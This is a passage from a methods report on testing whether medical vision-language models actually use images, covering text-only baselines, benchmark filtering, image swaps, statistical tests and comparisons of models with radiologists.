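Questions with misleading text rise from 20% of the benchmark to about half of the 339 questions that remain. A model that ignored the images would score about 14% on the remaining questions if it answered them again, below the chance level of 20%.

B-Clean has a reasonable defence. A model that reads half of the images correctly and otherwise repeats its text-only answer would score 71% on the full invented benchmark. After cleaning, it would score 50%, because all its text-only answers to the remaining questions are wrong. The cleaned score would equal the share of images the model can read, which is what the evaluator wanted to know.

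That defence works only if a model that can read an image still uses it when the text is misleading. The earlier experiments with contradictory reports and invented histories suggest that models often don't. If half the questions in a set have misleading text, the score therefore measures resistance to that text as well as vision. Resistance to text is worth measuring, but a reader can't tell from a low score which of the two the model lacks.

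### When a model scores below chance with the image

GPT-5.1 answered about 37 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions correctly. Random choice would have produced about 53, and luck alone would leave a guesser that far behind only about once in a hundred tries. The two Gemini models scored close to chance. Any of the five explanations from the first section could produce a score below chance on a filtered set:

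| Explanation | How it could push the score below chance |
|---|---|
| Wording or memory | A wrong option is the longest, or the model remembers a similar question with another answer, and it follows that cue despite the image |
| Informative history | The tall young smoker turns out to have pneumonia, and the model keeps to the pneumothorax that his history suggests |
| Misleading image | The history and the image both point to the same wrong option |
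| Misreading or disturbance | The model sees enough to be drawn to a lookalike option, or handles the question worse when any image is present |
| Answer key | The model gives the medically correct answer, and the key marks it wrong |

An evaluator can test the first two by counting how often the model repeats its wrong text-only answer when it gets the image. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4,500 questions about unusual scenes, such as a boy writing the wrong answer to a sum. It left out the questions each model had answered correctly without the image. On the rest, GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. These repeats made up nearly nine-tenths of each model's errors.

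The researchers worded these questions to suggest a wrong answer, so the results don't show how often this happens in medicine. The same count would be easy to make on the cleaned MicroVQA. If most of GPT-5.1's errors there repeat its text-only answers, the text is probably overriding the images, whereas mostly new errors would make misreading of the images more likely.

B-Clean deletes every question that a model answered correctly without the image, including those it then got wrong with the image. A model would probably get the question about the pulmonary embolism and the skin fold right from the history alone, so B-Clean would delete it. Because these questions are gone, text-only accuracy on the cleaned set is always zero, and the image gain can't be negative. Anyone investigating whether images do harm should therefore use the uncleaned benchmark.

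Most questions with faulty answer keys, however, remain after filtering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and each model picks the keyed option on 10% of them. Removing every question on which any of three models picks the keyed option would leave about 36 of the 50. If 230 questions remain in total, the faulty share rises from 5% to 16%, and a perfect reader could score no more than about 84%. Wang and colleagues found many such faults among the errors on their own filtered subset.

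MicroVQA's scores may also have fallen furthest partly because its developers had already rewritten the questions until text-only models failed them. B-Clean then selected a second time for questions that models fail without the images. The images are also difficult. Biologists scored only 50.3% on the full benchmark, though many of the questions were outside their specialty.

Running the models again without images on the cleaned set takes little compute and gives a baseline that the first run cannot, because the first run was used to choose the questions. If GPT-5.1 scored 15% without images, as it did with them, the images would be adding nothing to its score on those 240 questions. If it scored 5%, they would be adding about 10 points.

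### Asking clinicians which questions need the image

Clinicians can mark the questions that need an image before any model has answered them, so their choice doesn't favour questions that these particular models get wrong.

The main drawback is the time this takes. Experts took about five minutes to check each MicroVQA question. At that rate, one clinician would need about 167 hours for the 2,000 questions of MedXpertQA-MM, and a second opinion would double that.

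GPT-5's text-only score on the 175 clinician-selected questions suggests that the marks can also be wrong. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements with model behaviour on 3,000 questions from three non-medical benchmarks. People judged whether each question could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Labels based on the differences in models' scores matched the human labels 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random labels. The paper's own method, which also estimates how the relevant information is divided between image and text, matched them 61.3% of the time.

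Either side of this disagreement could be wrong. Models that can't read a graph will fail with or without it, which makes the graph look irrelevant. But someone who doesn't know a fact may mark the image as necessary when a better-informed reader could answer without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels depend on what the annotators know. Having clinicians answer without the image, as described earlier, is slower but more reliable than asking them whether they could.

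### Removing only what models answer reliably

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used them to turn MMMU into the harder benchmark that B-Clean later cut down. They asked four open language models each question ten times without its images, and required an answer every time. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and they removed any question that at least three of the four models could answer.

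They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts working with GPT-4o increased the number of options from four to ten. The experts also rejected 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

Lucky guesses will cause this filter to remove very few questions. A model that guesses at random among four options on each run has about a 2% chance of answering a question correctly more than five times in ten, and the chance that at least three of four such models do so is about 3 in 100,000. But a model that always picks the same letter when it doesn't know the answer will get the same questions right every time, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between runs.

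The threshold also affects which questions are removed. *See2Think* (2026) removes a question if a model answers it correctly in at least three of five tries, which a random guesser with four options would do about 10% of the time. The model receives a written description instead of the image. In radiology, giving the model a description would remove many sound questions, because a good description of a film often contains the finding.

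Yue and colleagues lowered the scores of text-only models with MMMU-Pro, but newer models still answer many of its questions without the images. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly, Gemini-2.5-Pro 49.6% and Gemini-3-Pro 44.6%. Asadi and colleagues describe the version they used as having four options, so it lacked the six extra distractors. The original filter also kept questions that only two of the four language models could answer. The newer models have more knowledge than those of 2024, and their training data may have included the questions.

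Forty answers per question means generating 80,000 answers for a set of 2,000 questions, compared with 6,000 for B-Clean with three models. Making the filter more reliable also does not remove the bias. In the invented benchmark, a perfect filter would remove exactly the 500 questions whose text points to the right option. Misleading text would then affect 200 of the remaining 500 questions, or 40%, which is twice the original share.

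### Filtering with models outside the comparison

In B-Clean, the set of questions depends on which models are being compared, so adding a model changes the set. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with those of models not used in the cleaning. Filtering with models outside the comparison gives a fixed set that anyone can use later. For example, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question when a panel of small open models averages at least two-thirds on it without the image.

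A filter built from models outside the comparison may share tendencies with some of the models being compared. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same base model as the filter. The rankings also changed with the choice of filter, and filtering tended to select examples on which human annotators disagreed. B-Clean at least applies the same rule to every model in the comparison.

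Filtering with outside models may also leave in questions that a new model can answer from the text alone. Ma and colleagues found that different models' text-only answers agreed less than 80% of the time, even on questions meant to trigger common expectations.

Developers can also train a text-only model to act as the filter. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide a benchmark into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. This took 36 minutes on one chip for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, a set about the layout of rooms in videos. The method suits benchmarks generated from templates, such as many sets of chest X-ray questions.

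Brown and colleagues also compare their filtering with removing the same number of questions at random, a control that any filter should have. On VSI-Bench, rules based on the pattern of correct answers removed 54% of the questions and raised one trained model's image gain from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions whose answers were easiest to learn raised another model's gain from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from random removals.

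The trained filter learned little from MMMU's text, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o seems to get most of these right from general knowledge, and the filter isn't designed to remove questions that can be answered that way. Deleting questions can also create new patterns in the remaining answers, so the evaluator should repeat the test afterwards.

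### Repairing the wording

Rewriting a question keeps its image and medical content in use, which matters when cases are scarce. Burgess and colleagues rewrote every question in MicroVQA. In their first attempt, a language model turned the experts' notes into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered 93% of them correctly without the images.

A program called RefineBot rewrites questions that can be answered without the image. GPT-4o first answers a question without the image and explains how. A second step rewrites the question and its distractors to block that strategy, and a third checks that the meaning has not changed. These steps repeat until the model answers incorrectly, and both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet must get the final version wrong. When given the images, GPT-4o scored 79.7% on the original questions and 46.8% on the rewritten ones. o1, which was not used in the rewriting,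 fell from 81.6% to 52.8%.

The experts then checked all 1,042 questions, about 87 hours of work at five minutes per question. This check is essential because a rewritten distractor can be a better answer than the official one.

Later models still scored well above chance on RefineBot's questions without the images. One reason may be that RefineBot's prompt told GPT-4o the image was missing, which can lower text-only accuracy. Because RefineBot stops rewriting a question when the model fails, it will also have selected some wordings that point the model to a wrong option. The matched repairs by Wang and colleagues avoid this selection by editing one suspected cue at a time, regardless of how the models then answer, but they work only where a safe edit exists.

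### Writing pairs whose answer depends on the image

A pair is one question with two images that have different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that relies only on the text will give the same answer twice and get no credit. Random guessing gets credit on 25% of yes-or-no pairs and 4% of five-option pairs. The evaluator doesn't have to remove questions based on how a model answered them, which avoids the selection problem.

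Goyal and colleagues built such pairs from everyday photographs. For yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label produces a pair with little extra work, if the labels are correct. Other medical questions need an expert to find a second image and confirm its answer. MicroVQA's experts needed 30 to 40 minutes to write each question. At that rate, adding a second image to 500 questions would take roughly 250 to 330 hours. The work may go faster when the question already exists, or slower when the disease is rare.

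As with other swaps, long histories are a problem because a history that fits one film may conflict with the other. The question writer can shorten the history until it fits both films, but the question then no longer tests whether a model can weigh a misleading film against an informative history. A benchmark meant to test that skill also needs unpaired questions with full histories.

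## A study design that separates the explanations, with a worked example

Filters, repairs and paired images all change the benchmark. An evaluator who wants to explain a model's score on the existing questions can keep those questions unchanged and vary what the model receives. No single variation separates all five explanations, but several together separate most of them.

### Fix the claim and classify the questions

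Testing whether a model can read chest films means checking whether its answers depend on what the films show. Whether any model can pass the benchmark without the images is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the text reveals about the correct answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before running any tests and to inspect the questions by hand where possible. Evaluators should also write down the main comparison, the smallest difference that would matter, and the result that would count against their claim.

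Someone who has not seen the model's answers then classifies each question by image type, what is being asked, how much history is given, and where the correct answer came from. They also record which questions concern the same patient, because the analysis has to treat those questions as a group.

### Choose the conditions

The design uses nine conditions, most of them from studies described earlier:

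- Full input is the ordinary test.
- Text only is silent removal of the image.
- Options only withholds the question as well, as Wang and colleagues did.
- Image only supplies the image, the options and a bare question such as "What is the diagnosis?", but no history.
- Unrelated image keeps the full text and adds a medical image of another part of the body.
- The same-answer swap uses another patient's image with the same correct answer, as in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues.
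- The opposite-answer swap uses an image that makes one of the wrong options correct, as Gu and colleagues did, and scores the model on the new answer.
- Written findings replace the image with an expert's description of it, as Horiuchi and colleagues did.
- Experts answer the same questions with and without the image.

The table shows how the score should change if one explanation holds for all the questions in a group. The first row gives the baseline for each column. The last row lists, by number, the explanations that a column does not distinguish, so "1=2" means that a wording cue and a sufficient history would look the same in that column.

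| Explanation | Full input | Text only | Options only | Image only | Unrelated image | Same-answer swap | Opposite-answer swap | Written findings | Experts with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Text only | Chance | Chance | Chance | Text only | Full input | Full input | Full input | Experts without image |
| 1. Wording cue or memory | Stay | Rise | Rise | Rise | Stay | Stay | Fall | Stay | Rise |
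| 2. Sufficient history | Stay | Rise | Stay | Either | Stay | Stay | Fall | Stay | Stay |
| 3. Misleading image | Fall | Rise | Stay | Fall | Stay | Rise | Rise | Stay | Fall |
| 4a. Misread image | Fall | Rise | Stay | Fall | Stay | Stay | Stay | Rise | Rise |
| 4b. Disturbance by any image | Fall | Rise | Stay | Either | Fall | Stay | Stay | Rise | Rise |
| 5. Answer key from text | Fall | Rise | Stay | Fall | Stay | Rise | Rise | Stay | Fall |
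| Not separated | 1=2; 3=4a=4b=5 | All | 2=3=4a=4b=5 | 3=4a=5; 2 and 4b from any | 1=2=3=4a=5 | 1=2=4a=4b; 3=5 | 1=2; 3=5; 4a=4b | 1=2=3=5; 4a=4b | 1=4a=4b; 3=5 |

Every explanation predicts a text-only score above chance, so a high text-only score cannot distinguish them. Testing a model on the options alone detects cues in the options and memorised sets of options, but not cues in the question.

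A misleading image and a faulty answer key have the same entry in every column, because in both cases the image points to one answer and the key records another. Telling them apart requires the better evidence described earlier, such as a new expert reading of the image or, for a question about the disease itself, a biopsy.

Some predictions are weaker when the history is long. A model may then be right to keep its answer after an opposite-answer swap, and experts may gain nothing from a sound image. The swaps are therefore most informative on questions with short histories.

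### Set the prompt and the treatment of refusals

The prompt should differ between conditions only in the part under test, and it should ask for the answer in a fixed format. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues swapped films without supplying the report, 10%, 12% or 17% of answers changed, depending on how they extracted the answer. When the prompt asked for Yes or No, the three extraction methods agreed to within one percentage point.

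The evaluator should test the prompt on questions from outside the benchmark and then keep it fixed. If a change is unavoidable, the International Network advises recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. That sample should include refusals from every condition.

Refusals need their own count in each condition, and the two accuracy figures described earlier.

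### Run repeats

Five runs per condition are a reasonable default. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering it six times cuts it by five-ninths. Unlimited repeats would cut it by only two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

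Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is not a good substitute. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question. The evaluator should test the model at the temperature people will use.

Repeats also allow a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes as a comparison of two samples from the same model. Here, the evaluator would run the text-only condition ten times and compare two batches of five to see how many answers change by chance.

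### Analyse the questions in pairs

With five runs, a question can count as right if at least three answers are correct. The evaluator sorts the questions into the four groups of the paired table and applies McNemar's test. Questions about the same patient are not independent, so the evaluator has to calculate the confidence interval from patients rather than questions. Miller examined one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions on each passage, where this kind of correction tripled the standard error. Making up for that would take about nine times as many questions.

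Larger studies could use mixed models instead. The US standards institute NIST found that these models can quantify the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, and they also estimate each question's difficulty.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the images add nothing. To support that claim, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, say 5 points, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the image gain lies within it. If the margin is wide, the claim tells readers little. With a margin of 10 points, Lotfinia and colleagues found two models equivalent to a text-only control, even though both had significantly outperformed it.

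The remaining conditions take more work, because someone has to find matching images, write findings or recruit experts. They can be limited to the questions that the model appears to answer worse with the images, provided that the difference recurs in fresh runs, and a random sample of about 100 questions from the whole benchmark, which shows what is typical.

### Have experts answer the disputed questions

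Experts should answer the questions themselves rather than guess why the model got them wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues gave two radiologists 22 cases, nearly all of them model errors, and asked them to classify each by likely cause. The radiologists agreed on only seven.

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes two established radiology designs for such a study. In a fully crossed design, every reader interprets every case under both conditions, in random order. The two readings are often at least a month apart, so that readers are less likely to remember the case. In a split-plot design, the researchers divide the cases among groups of readers.

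The two-group arrangement described earlier is a variant of the split design. With ten experts, five would answer each question with its image and the other five without it. At two minutes a question, 180 questions would take each expert six hours. The experts should not see the model's answers or know which questions are in dispute.

Ten experts is a modest number, but it meets the usual advice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study with 17 radiologists, cites Hillis and Schartz's recommendation of at least four readers if the results are meant to apply to other readers and other cases. The analysis has to allow for differences between experts as well as between questions. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* presents software for planning how many of each to use.

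The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, asks for test methods specified in advance and enough cases from each important subgroup. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about portable chest films, for example, should make sure that both the disputed questions and the random sample include enough of them.

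### Three results behind the same two scores

All the numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 600 four-option questions, each about a different patient. Every correct answer comes from a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness, so a report-derived key is not a concern. A model answers 396 questions (66%) correctly with the images and 408 (68%) without them. The evaluator has set a margin of 5 percentage points.

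Here are three sets of results that would produce those scores. Each column heading names the explanation that set supports.

| Invented result | Wording cues | Misleading images | Misread images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 378 | 312 | 312 |
| Right only with the image (helped) | 18 | 84 | 84 |
| Right only without the image (harmed) | 30 | 96 | 96 |
| Wrong both ways | 174 | 108 | 108 |
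| McNemar p-value | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% interval for the image gain (points) | −3.9 to −0.1 | −5.7 to 1.7 | −5.7 to 1.7 |
| Options only | 56% | 29% | 28% |
| Image only | 58% | 55% | 38% |
| Unrelated image | 68% | 67% | 68% |

None of the p-values is below 0.05, so there is no good evidence that the images lower the score overall. In the null test, about 20 questions changed in each direction between two batches of runs with identical input. Variation of that size could explain most of the changes in the wording-cues result, but not the 180 changes in each of the other results.

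The unrelated image makes almost no difference in any of the three results, which is evidence against disturbance. The two results with 180 changes have identical paired counts, so these cannot distinguish misleading images from misread ones. The lower image-only score in the last column hints at misreading, but the model could have had trouble with those questions for other reasons.

#### Wording cues

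The options alone are enough for 56%, more than twice the chance level. The evaluator takes the random sample of 100 questions, on which the model gets 66 right with the images and 68 without, and runs four further tests:

- After the opposite-answer swap, the model chooses the new answer on 12 questions and keeps its original answer on most of the others.
- Rewriting all four options to a similar length and level of detail lowers the text-only score from 68 to 41 and the full-input score from 66 to 45.
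- Rewording the questions and leaving the options alone lowers the text-only score only from 68 to 66.
- Experts score 44% without the images and 85% with them.

The score fell when the options were rewritten, which suggests that the model was using cues in their wording. Memory of the questions is a less likely explanation because rewording them made little difference, though the model could still have memorised the options. The history is not sufficient to explain the score either, since experts who had only the text got fewer than half of the questions right.

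After the repair, the model's text-only score is close to the experts' 44%. Its image gain is 4 points, compared with 41 for the experts. The cues had raised both of the model's scores and hidden how little the images help it. The evaluator should repair the options throughout the benchmark and test the model again before drawing any conclusion from its overall score.

#### Misleading images and misread images

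When the options reveal little and the images change many answers, the evaluator concentrates on the harmed questions. In fresh runs, the harm recurs on 80 of the 96. These are the results on those 80 questions:

| Invented result on 80 questions | Misleading images | Misread images |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, run again | 7 right | 7 right |
| Same-answer swap | 61 right | 15 right |
| Opposite-answer swap, new answer | 54 right | 13 right |
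| Written findings in place of the image | 12 right | 66 right |
| Experts without the image | 71% | 70% |
| Experts with the image | 43% | 89% |

The first row is a control for chance recovery. The other tests have to be compared with those 7 correct answers, not with zero.

In the misleading-images column, the model's accuracy recovers when it is given a different patient's image with the same diagnosis, and its answer usually changes to match an image that shows a different disease. It can therefore read images of this kind. But it still answers incorrectly when given an expert's description of the original image, and experts do much worse with that image than without it. The original images evidently mislead competent readers.

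These questions are worth keeping because clinicians need to be able to weigh a deceptive image against the history. Training the model to read images more accurately would not teach it that skill. The result applies to the 80 questions as a group, since five answers to each question with the image and five without are too few to prove that any particular image misleads.

If the correct answers had come from radiology reports, exactly the same results would have fitted a faulty key.

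In the misread-images column, giving the model a different patient's image barely helps, but with a written description it answers 66 of the 80 questions correctly. Experts do better with the images than without them. The images therefore contain the evidence, and the model fails to extract it.

The classification made at the start shows whether the harmed questions are concentrated in one type of image. Suppose 60 of the 80 harmed questions are about chest films, which make up only 200 of the 600 questions. The developers then know where to improve the model, and a hospital knows which images not to rely on it for. Deleting the harmed questions would raise the model's score and hide this weakness.

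A real set of 80 questions would probably be a mixture. The evaluator should report how many recover with a new image, how many with written findings, and how many with neither, both overall and for each type of image.

### How many questions are needed

The number of questions depends on how often the result changes between the two conditions, as well as on the size of the difference. Let *d* be the difference in accuracy and *D* the share of questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol of a dental trial, includes the usual formula for paired results. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it becomes

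*n* = [1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − *d*²)]² ÷ *d*²

To detect a 5-point difference, an evaluator needs about 312 questions if 10% of the results change, and about 626 if 20% do. If 30% change, as in the misleading-images and misread-images results, the evaluator needs about 940. Detecting a 2-point difference, like the one in the example, would take about 1,960 questions even if only 10% of the results change.

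An evaluator can also start from the size of the benchmark and calculate the smallest difference they can reliably detect. With 600 questions, that difference is about 3 points if 8% of the results change, as in the wording-cues result, and about 6 points if 30% do.

According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, *D* lies between the difference in the two accuracies and the rate expected if the two results were unrelated. For scores of 66% and 68%, that range is 2% to 44%, wide enough to make a pilot worthwhile. The evaluator can count the changes in the first 100 questions, without checking which condition did better, and then set the final number of questions.

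Repeating each question lowers the requirement because it removes some of the chance changes. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The number of pairs needed also depends a little on the choice of test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test and finds that the exact version needs noticeably more pairs than the usual approximation. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, needs barely more than the approximation.

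### A reduced version for a commercial model and a public benchmark

An evaluator without experts or access to a model's internals can still run much of this design. Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open models, but they point out that swaps require only the answers, so they also work on closed systems.

For 600 questions, a workable plan is:

1. Run full input and text only three times each.
2. Run options only and an unrelated image once each.
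3. Choose 100 questions at random from those with a suitable replacement image, and run both swaps on them three times.

This comes to 5,400 answers. The benchmark can supply the images for the swaps. Questions with the same correct diagnosis can exchange images. For an opposite-answer swap, a question that lists pericarditis as a wrong option can use an image from a question whose correct answer is pericarditis. The evaluator should look at every replacement, since an image of the wrong body part would reveal the swap.

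A company can update a commercial model without notice. If the evaluator did all the full-input runs one week and all the text-only runs the next, an update between them could look like an effect of the images. Mixing the conditions within each session prevents this, and the evaluator should record the model's version and the dates. Some chest X-ray collections, including MIMIC-CXR, come with a data use agreement, so the evaluator needs to check the terms before sending images to an outside company.

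Two free tools can do the statistics. G*Power calculates sample sizes for McNemar's test, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired comparisons and repeated answers. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains the G*Power calculation step by step. With only 150 questions, and 20% of results changing, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, but not one much smaller.

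The reduced version can show whether the options reveal the answers, whether any image disrupts the model, and whether its answers change with the images. It cannot show whether the history is sufficient, because testing that requires experts to answer without the image. If a same-answer swap corrects the model's answers to many of the harmed questions, either the original images or their answer keys are at fault, and the evaluator cannot tell which. Publishing a list of those questions, with the model's answers in each condition, would let someone with clinical expertise continue the work.

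## Judging a clinical claim that rests on a benchmark

A hospital considering an AI model will rarely have run tests like these itself. It usually has a benchmark score from the developer and a claim based on that score. The table lists four common claims, from weakest to strongest, and the results relevant to each.

| Claim | Supported by | Weakened by | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores X on a medical image benchmark | A rerun with the same score | A scoring error, or an unusual treatment of refusals | Any text-only score, however high |
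| It uses the images | Answers that follow the label when another patient's image replaces the original | Answers that stay the same after opposite-answer swaps | A small image gain on its own |
| It reads images as well as a radiologist | Similar scores for both on the same questions, and a similar gain from the images | A text-only score close to the radiologists' score with the images | A large image gain with no human comparison |
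| It is fit for patients | No ablation | Diagnoses based on images that never arrived | A high score or a large image gain |

### The score and the use of the image

The first claim is only about what happened in one test. A text-only score of 60% doesn't make a reported full-input score of 70% false, but mistakes in running or scoring the test can. According to a note on the leaderboard of PSF-Med (2026), the project on rephrased chest X-ray questions, an earlier version listed GPT-5-mini's replies under the name of a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to another note, earlier scripts recorded Yes as the correct answer to every question.

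Smaller errors are also common. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5's score on MedXpertQA-MM as 72.18%, which is the unweighted average of 69.99% on questions that need complex reasoning and 74.37% on the rest. The reasoning questions make up about 72% of the benchmark, so the score over all the questions is about 71.2%.

The same paper also makes the second claim. GPT-5 scored 29.26 points higher than GPT-4o on the reasoning questions and 26.18 points higher on the others, and Wang, Hu and colleagues take the size of this improvement as a sign that GPT-5 combines visual and textual cues better. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) repeats the inference. But GPT-5 also gained 26.33 and 25.30 points on MedXpertQA's text set, which has no images, so most of the improvement on the image questions could come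 from better medical reasoning. The comparison is rough because the text questions are different and have ten options instead of five. Running both models on the image questions without the images would show directly whether GPT-5 benefits more from the images than GPT-4o does.

The example that Wang, Hu and colleagues chose to illustrate GPT-5's ability has the same weakness. After vomiting repeatedly, a man has blood in his vomit and suprasternal crepitus, a crackling under the skin above the breastbone. GPT-5 correctly suspects a torn oesophagus and recommends a contrast swallow test to confirm it. The question comes with a CT scan, but a doctor could probably choose the right test without it, because the crepitus and the blood are both described in the text. GPT-5 mentions "CT changes" only as a sign of pancreatitis, which it gives as the cause of the vomiting.

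The ablation by Asadi and colleagues is better evidence that models of this generation use the images. Including the images raised GPT-5.1's score on the same benchmark by about 22 points. The claim is therefore probably true of GPT-5 too, even though its improvement over GPT-4o doesn't establish it. But the benchmark mixes different kinds of questions, and the swap results showed that a model can use the image for one kind and not for another, so a buyer needs evidence on the kind of question the product will answer.

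### Two claims to have beaten clinicians

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored far higher than "pre-licensed human experts" on MedXpertQA-MM. Pal, Lee and colleagues, in *ReXVQA*, make a similar claim for MedGemma on the chest X-ray benchmark they developed. Lotfinia and colleagues also compared models with people, and their result depended on the cases they used.

| Test | Who answered | Their accuracy | Highest model accuracy |
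|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | Senior medical students and trainees (pooled answers) | 45.5% | 72.2% (GPT-5) |
| ReXVQA, 200 random cases | Three radiology residents | 65.7%, 69.7%, 77.3% | 83.8% (MedGemma) |
| Lotfinia and colleagues, 200 balanced cases | Two board-certified radiologists | 82.0%, 86.0% | 73.0% |
| Lotfinia and colleagues, 80 cases, finding always present | Three board-certified radiologists | 58.8%, 73.8%, 81.3% | 100% (LLaVA-Med-7B) |

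*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the people in the first row as upper-year medical students or trainees preparing for licensing exams, so they were not experts in the usual sense. The researchers collected answers these people had already given to the original questions, rather than having them take the benchmark. Many questions had at least 500 responses, and some had up to 238,000. That many responses make the average stable, but pooled answers can't show how long people took or how hard they tried. A comparison with students and trainees can't support the claim by Wang, Hu and colleagues that "even experienced clinicians" struggle to match GPT-5 under time limits.

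The choice of questions also lowered the human score. Zuo and colleagues wanted a difficult benchmark, so they used human answers to find questions that people often got wrong. This filter cut the image questions from 10,868 to 5,133. They then used the same answers to calculate the human baseline. The same class might average 65% on a whole medical exam but 45% on its harder half.

A second filter removed questions that existing AI models answered reliably, which lowered those models' scores in the same way. But GPT-5 came out later, so the filter could not select for its particular mistakes. The comparison may also have favoured the humans because they answered the original questions, while the models answered reworded versions in which harder distractors had replaced some of the weak ones. Zuo and colleagues expect that these changes would have had little effect on human accuracy.

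Scores without the images give a further reason for doubt. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 49.2% on MedXpertQA-MM without the images and GPT-5.1 scored 43.9%, while the students and trainees scored 45.5% with them. By the GPT-5 paper's standard, Gemini-2.5-Pro would have surpassed human experts on medical image questions without receiving any images. Beating this baseline is therefore not evidence that a model reads images better than the students and trainees, although GPT-5 may well know more medicine than they do.

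The ReXVQA comparison is better controlled because the residents and the models answered the same questions. The three residents were in their third or fourth year of training. The preprint abstract of *ReXVQA* (2025) called the result a milestone at which AI "exceeds expert human evaluation". The published abstract omits the word "expert", but the main text still contains the full phrase.

MedGemma's lead over the best resident is small. The published percentages fit a set of 198 questions, of which MedGemma answered 166 correctly and the best resident 153. By McNemar's test, this 13-question difference is significant only if there were fewer than about 44 questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 62 such questions, and the difference would not be significant. MedGemma's lead over the average resident is larger, at 13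 percentage points, but three residents are too few to represent residents in general, let alone radiologists. Pal and colleagues also don't say in the main text what screens the residents used or how long they had.

The answer key may also have put the residents at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiology reports, so a correct reading of the image could be marked wrong. When a radiologist reviewed 220 questions, 10.8% had more than one valid answer and 3.3% contained findings not in the report. Pal and colleagues then revised the process and found only two errors in 300 later questions. The revision removes many of the faulty questions, but the key still comes from the report.

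The most serious problem is that the text-only super-guesser also beat the human average on ReXVQA, so MedGemma's lead may come from the text too. Testing MedGemma and the residents again without the images would show whether it does. If the residents dropped from 71% to 35% and MedGemma only from 84% to 75%, the lead would come from the text. If both dropped to 35%, the claim would be much stronger.

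### Radiologists and models on balanced cases

Lotfinia and colleagues gave two board-certified radiologists, with eight and ten years of experience, the same yes-or-no questions that the models had answered. The finding was present in half of the 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Every system was significantly less accurate than both radiologists. One of the eight was MedGemma-1.5-4B, a later version of the small model that outscored the residents on ReXVQA.

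The models that use the images differed from the radiologists mainly in false alarms. When the finding was absent, these models answered Yes in 40–49% of cases, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. They were not much worse at detecting findings. When the finding was present, they answered Yes in 73–95% of cases, compared with 86% and 90% for the radiologists.

False alarms matter more in a clinic than in a balanced test, because any given finding is absent in most patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a particular finding. A model with a false alarm rate of 40% would wrongly report it in 380 of the other 950, while a radiologist with a rate of 14% would do so in 133.

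The last row of the earlier table covers 80 cases that all have the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on them by answering Yes every time, and all three radiologists scored lower. MedGemma-27B scored 83.8% without any radiographs, also higher than each radiologist, though the difference from their majority answer was not significant. A developer could truthfully advertise either result as "more accurate than radiologists". The first things to check in any such comparison are therefore how many cases were normal and how often the model gave a false alarm.

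In this reader study, the radiologists saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, which probably helped the radiologists. Because the labels came from reports, some of the radiologists' apparent errors may also have been correct readings. The two radiologists gave the same answer in only 81% of cases. Two radiologists, like three residents, are too few to represent the profession, and none of the eight systems was a leading commercial model. The study is good evidence that those systems fell short of those radiologists, but a newer model could do better.

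### The objection that the models are old

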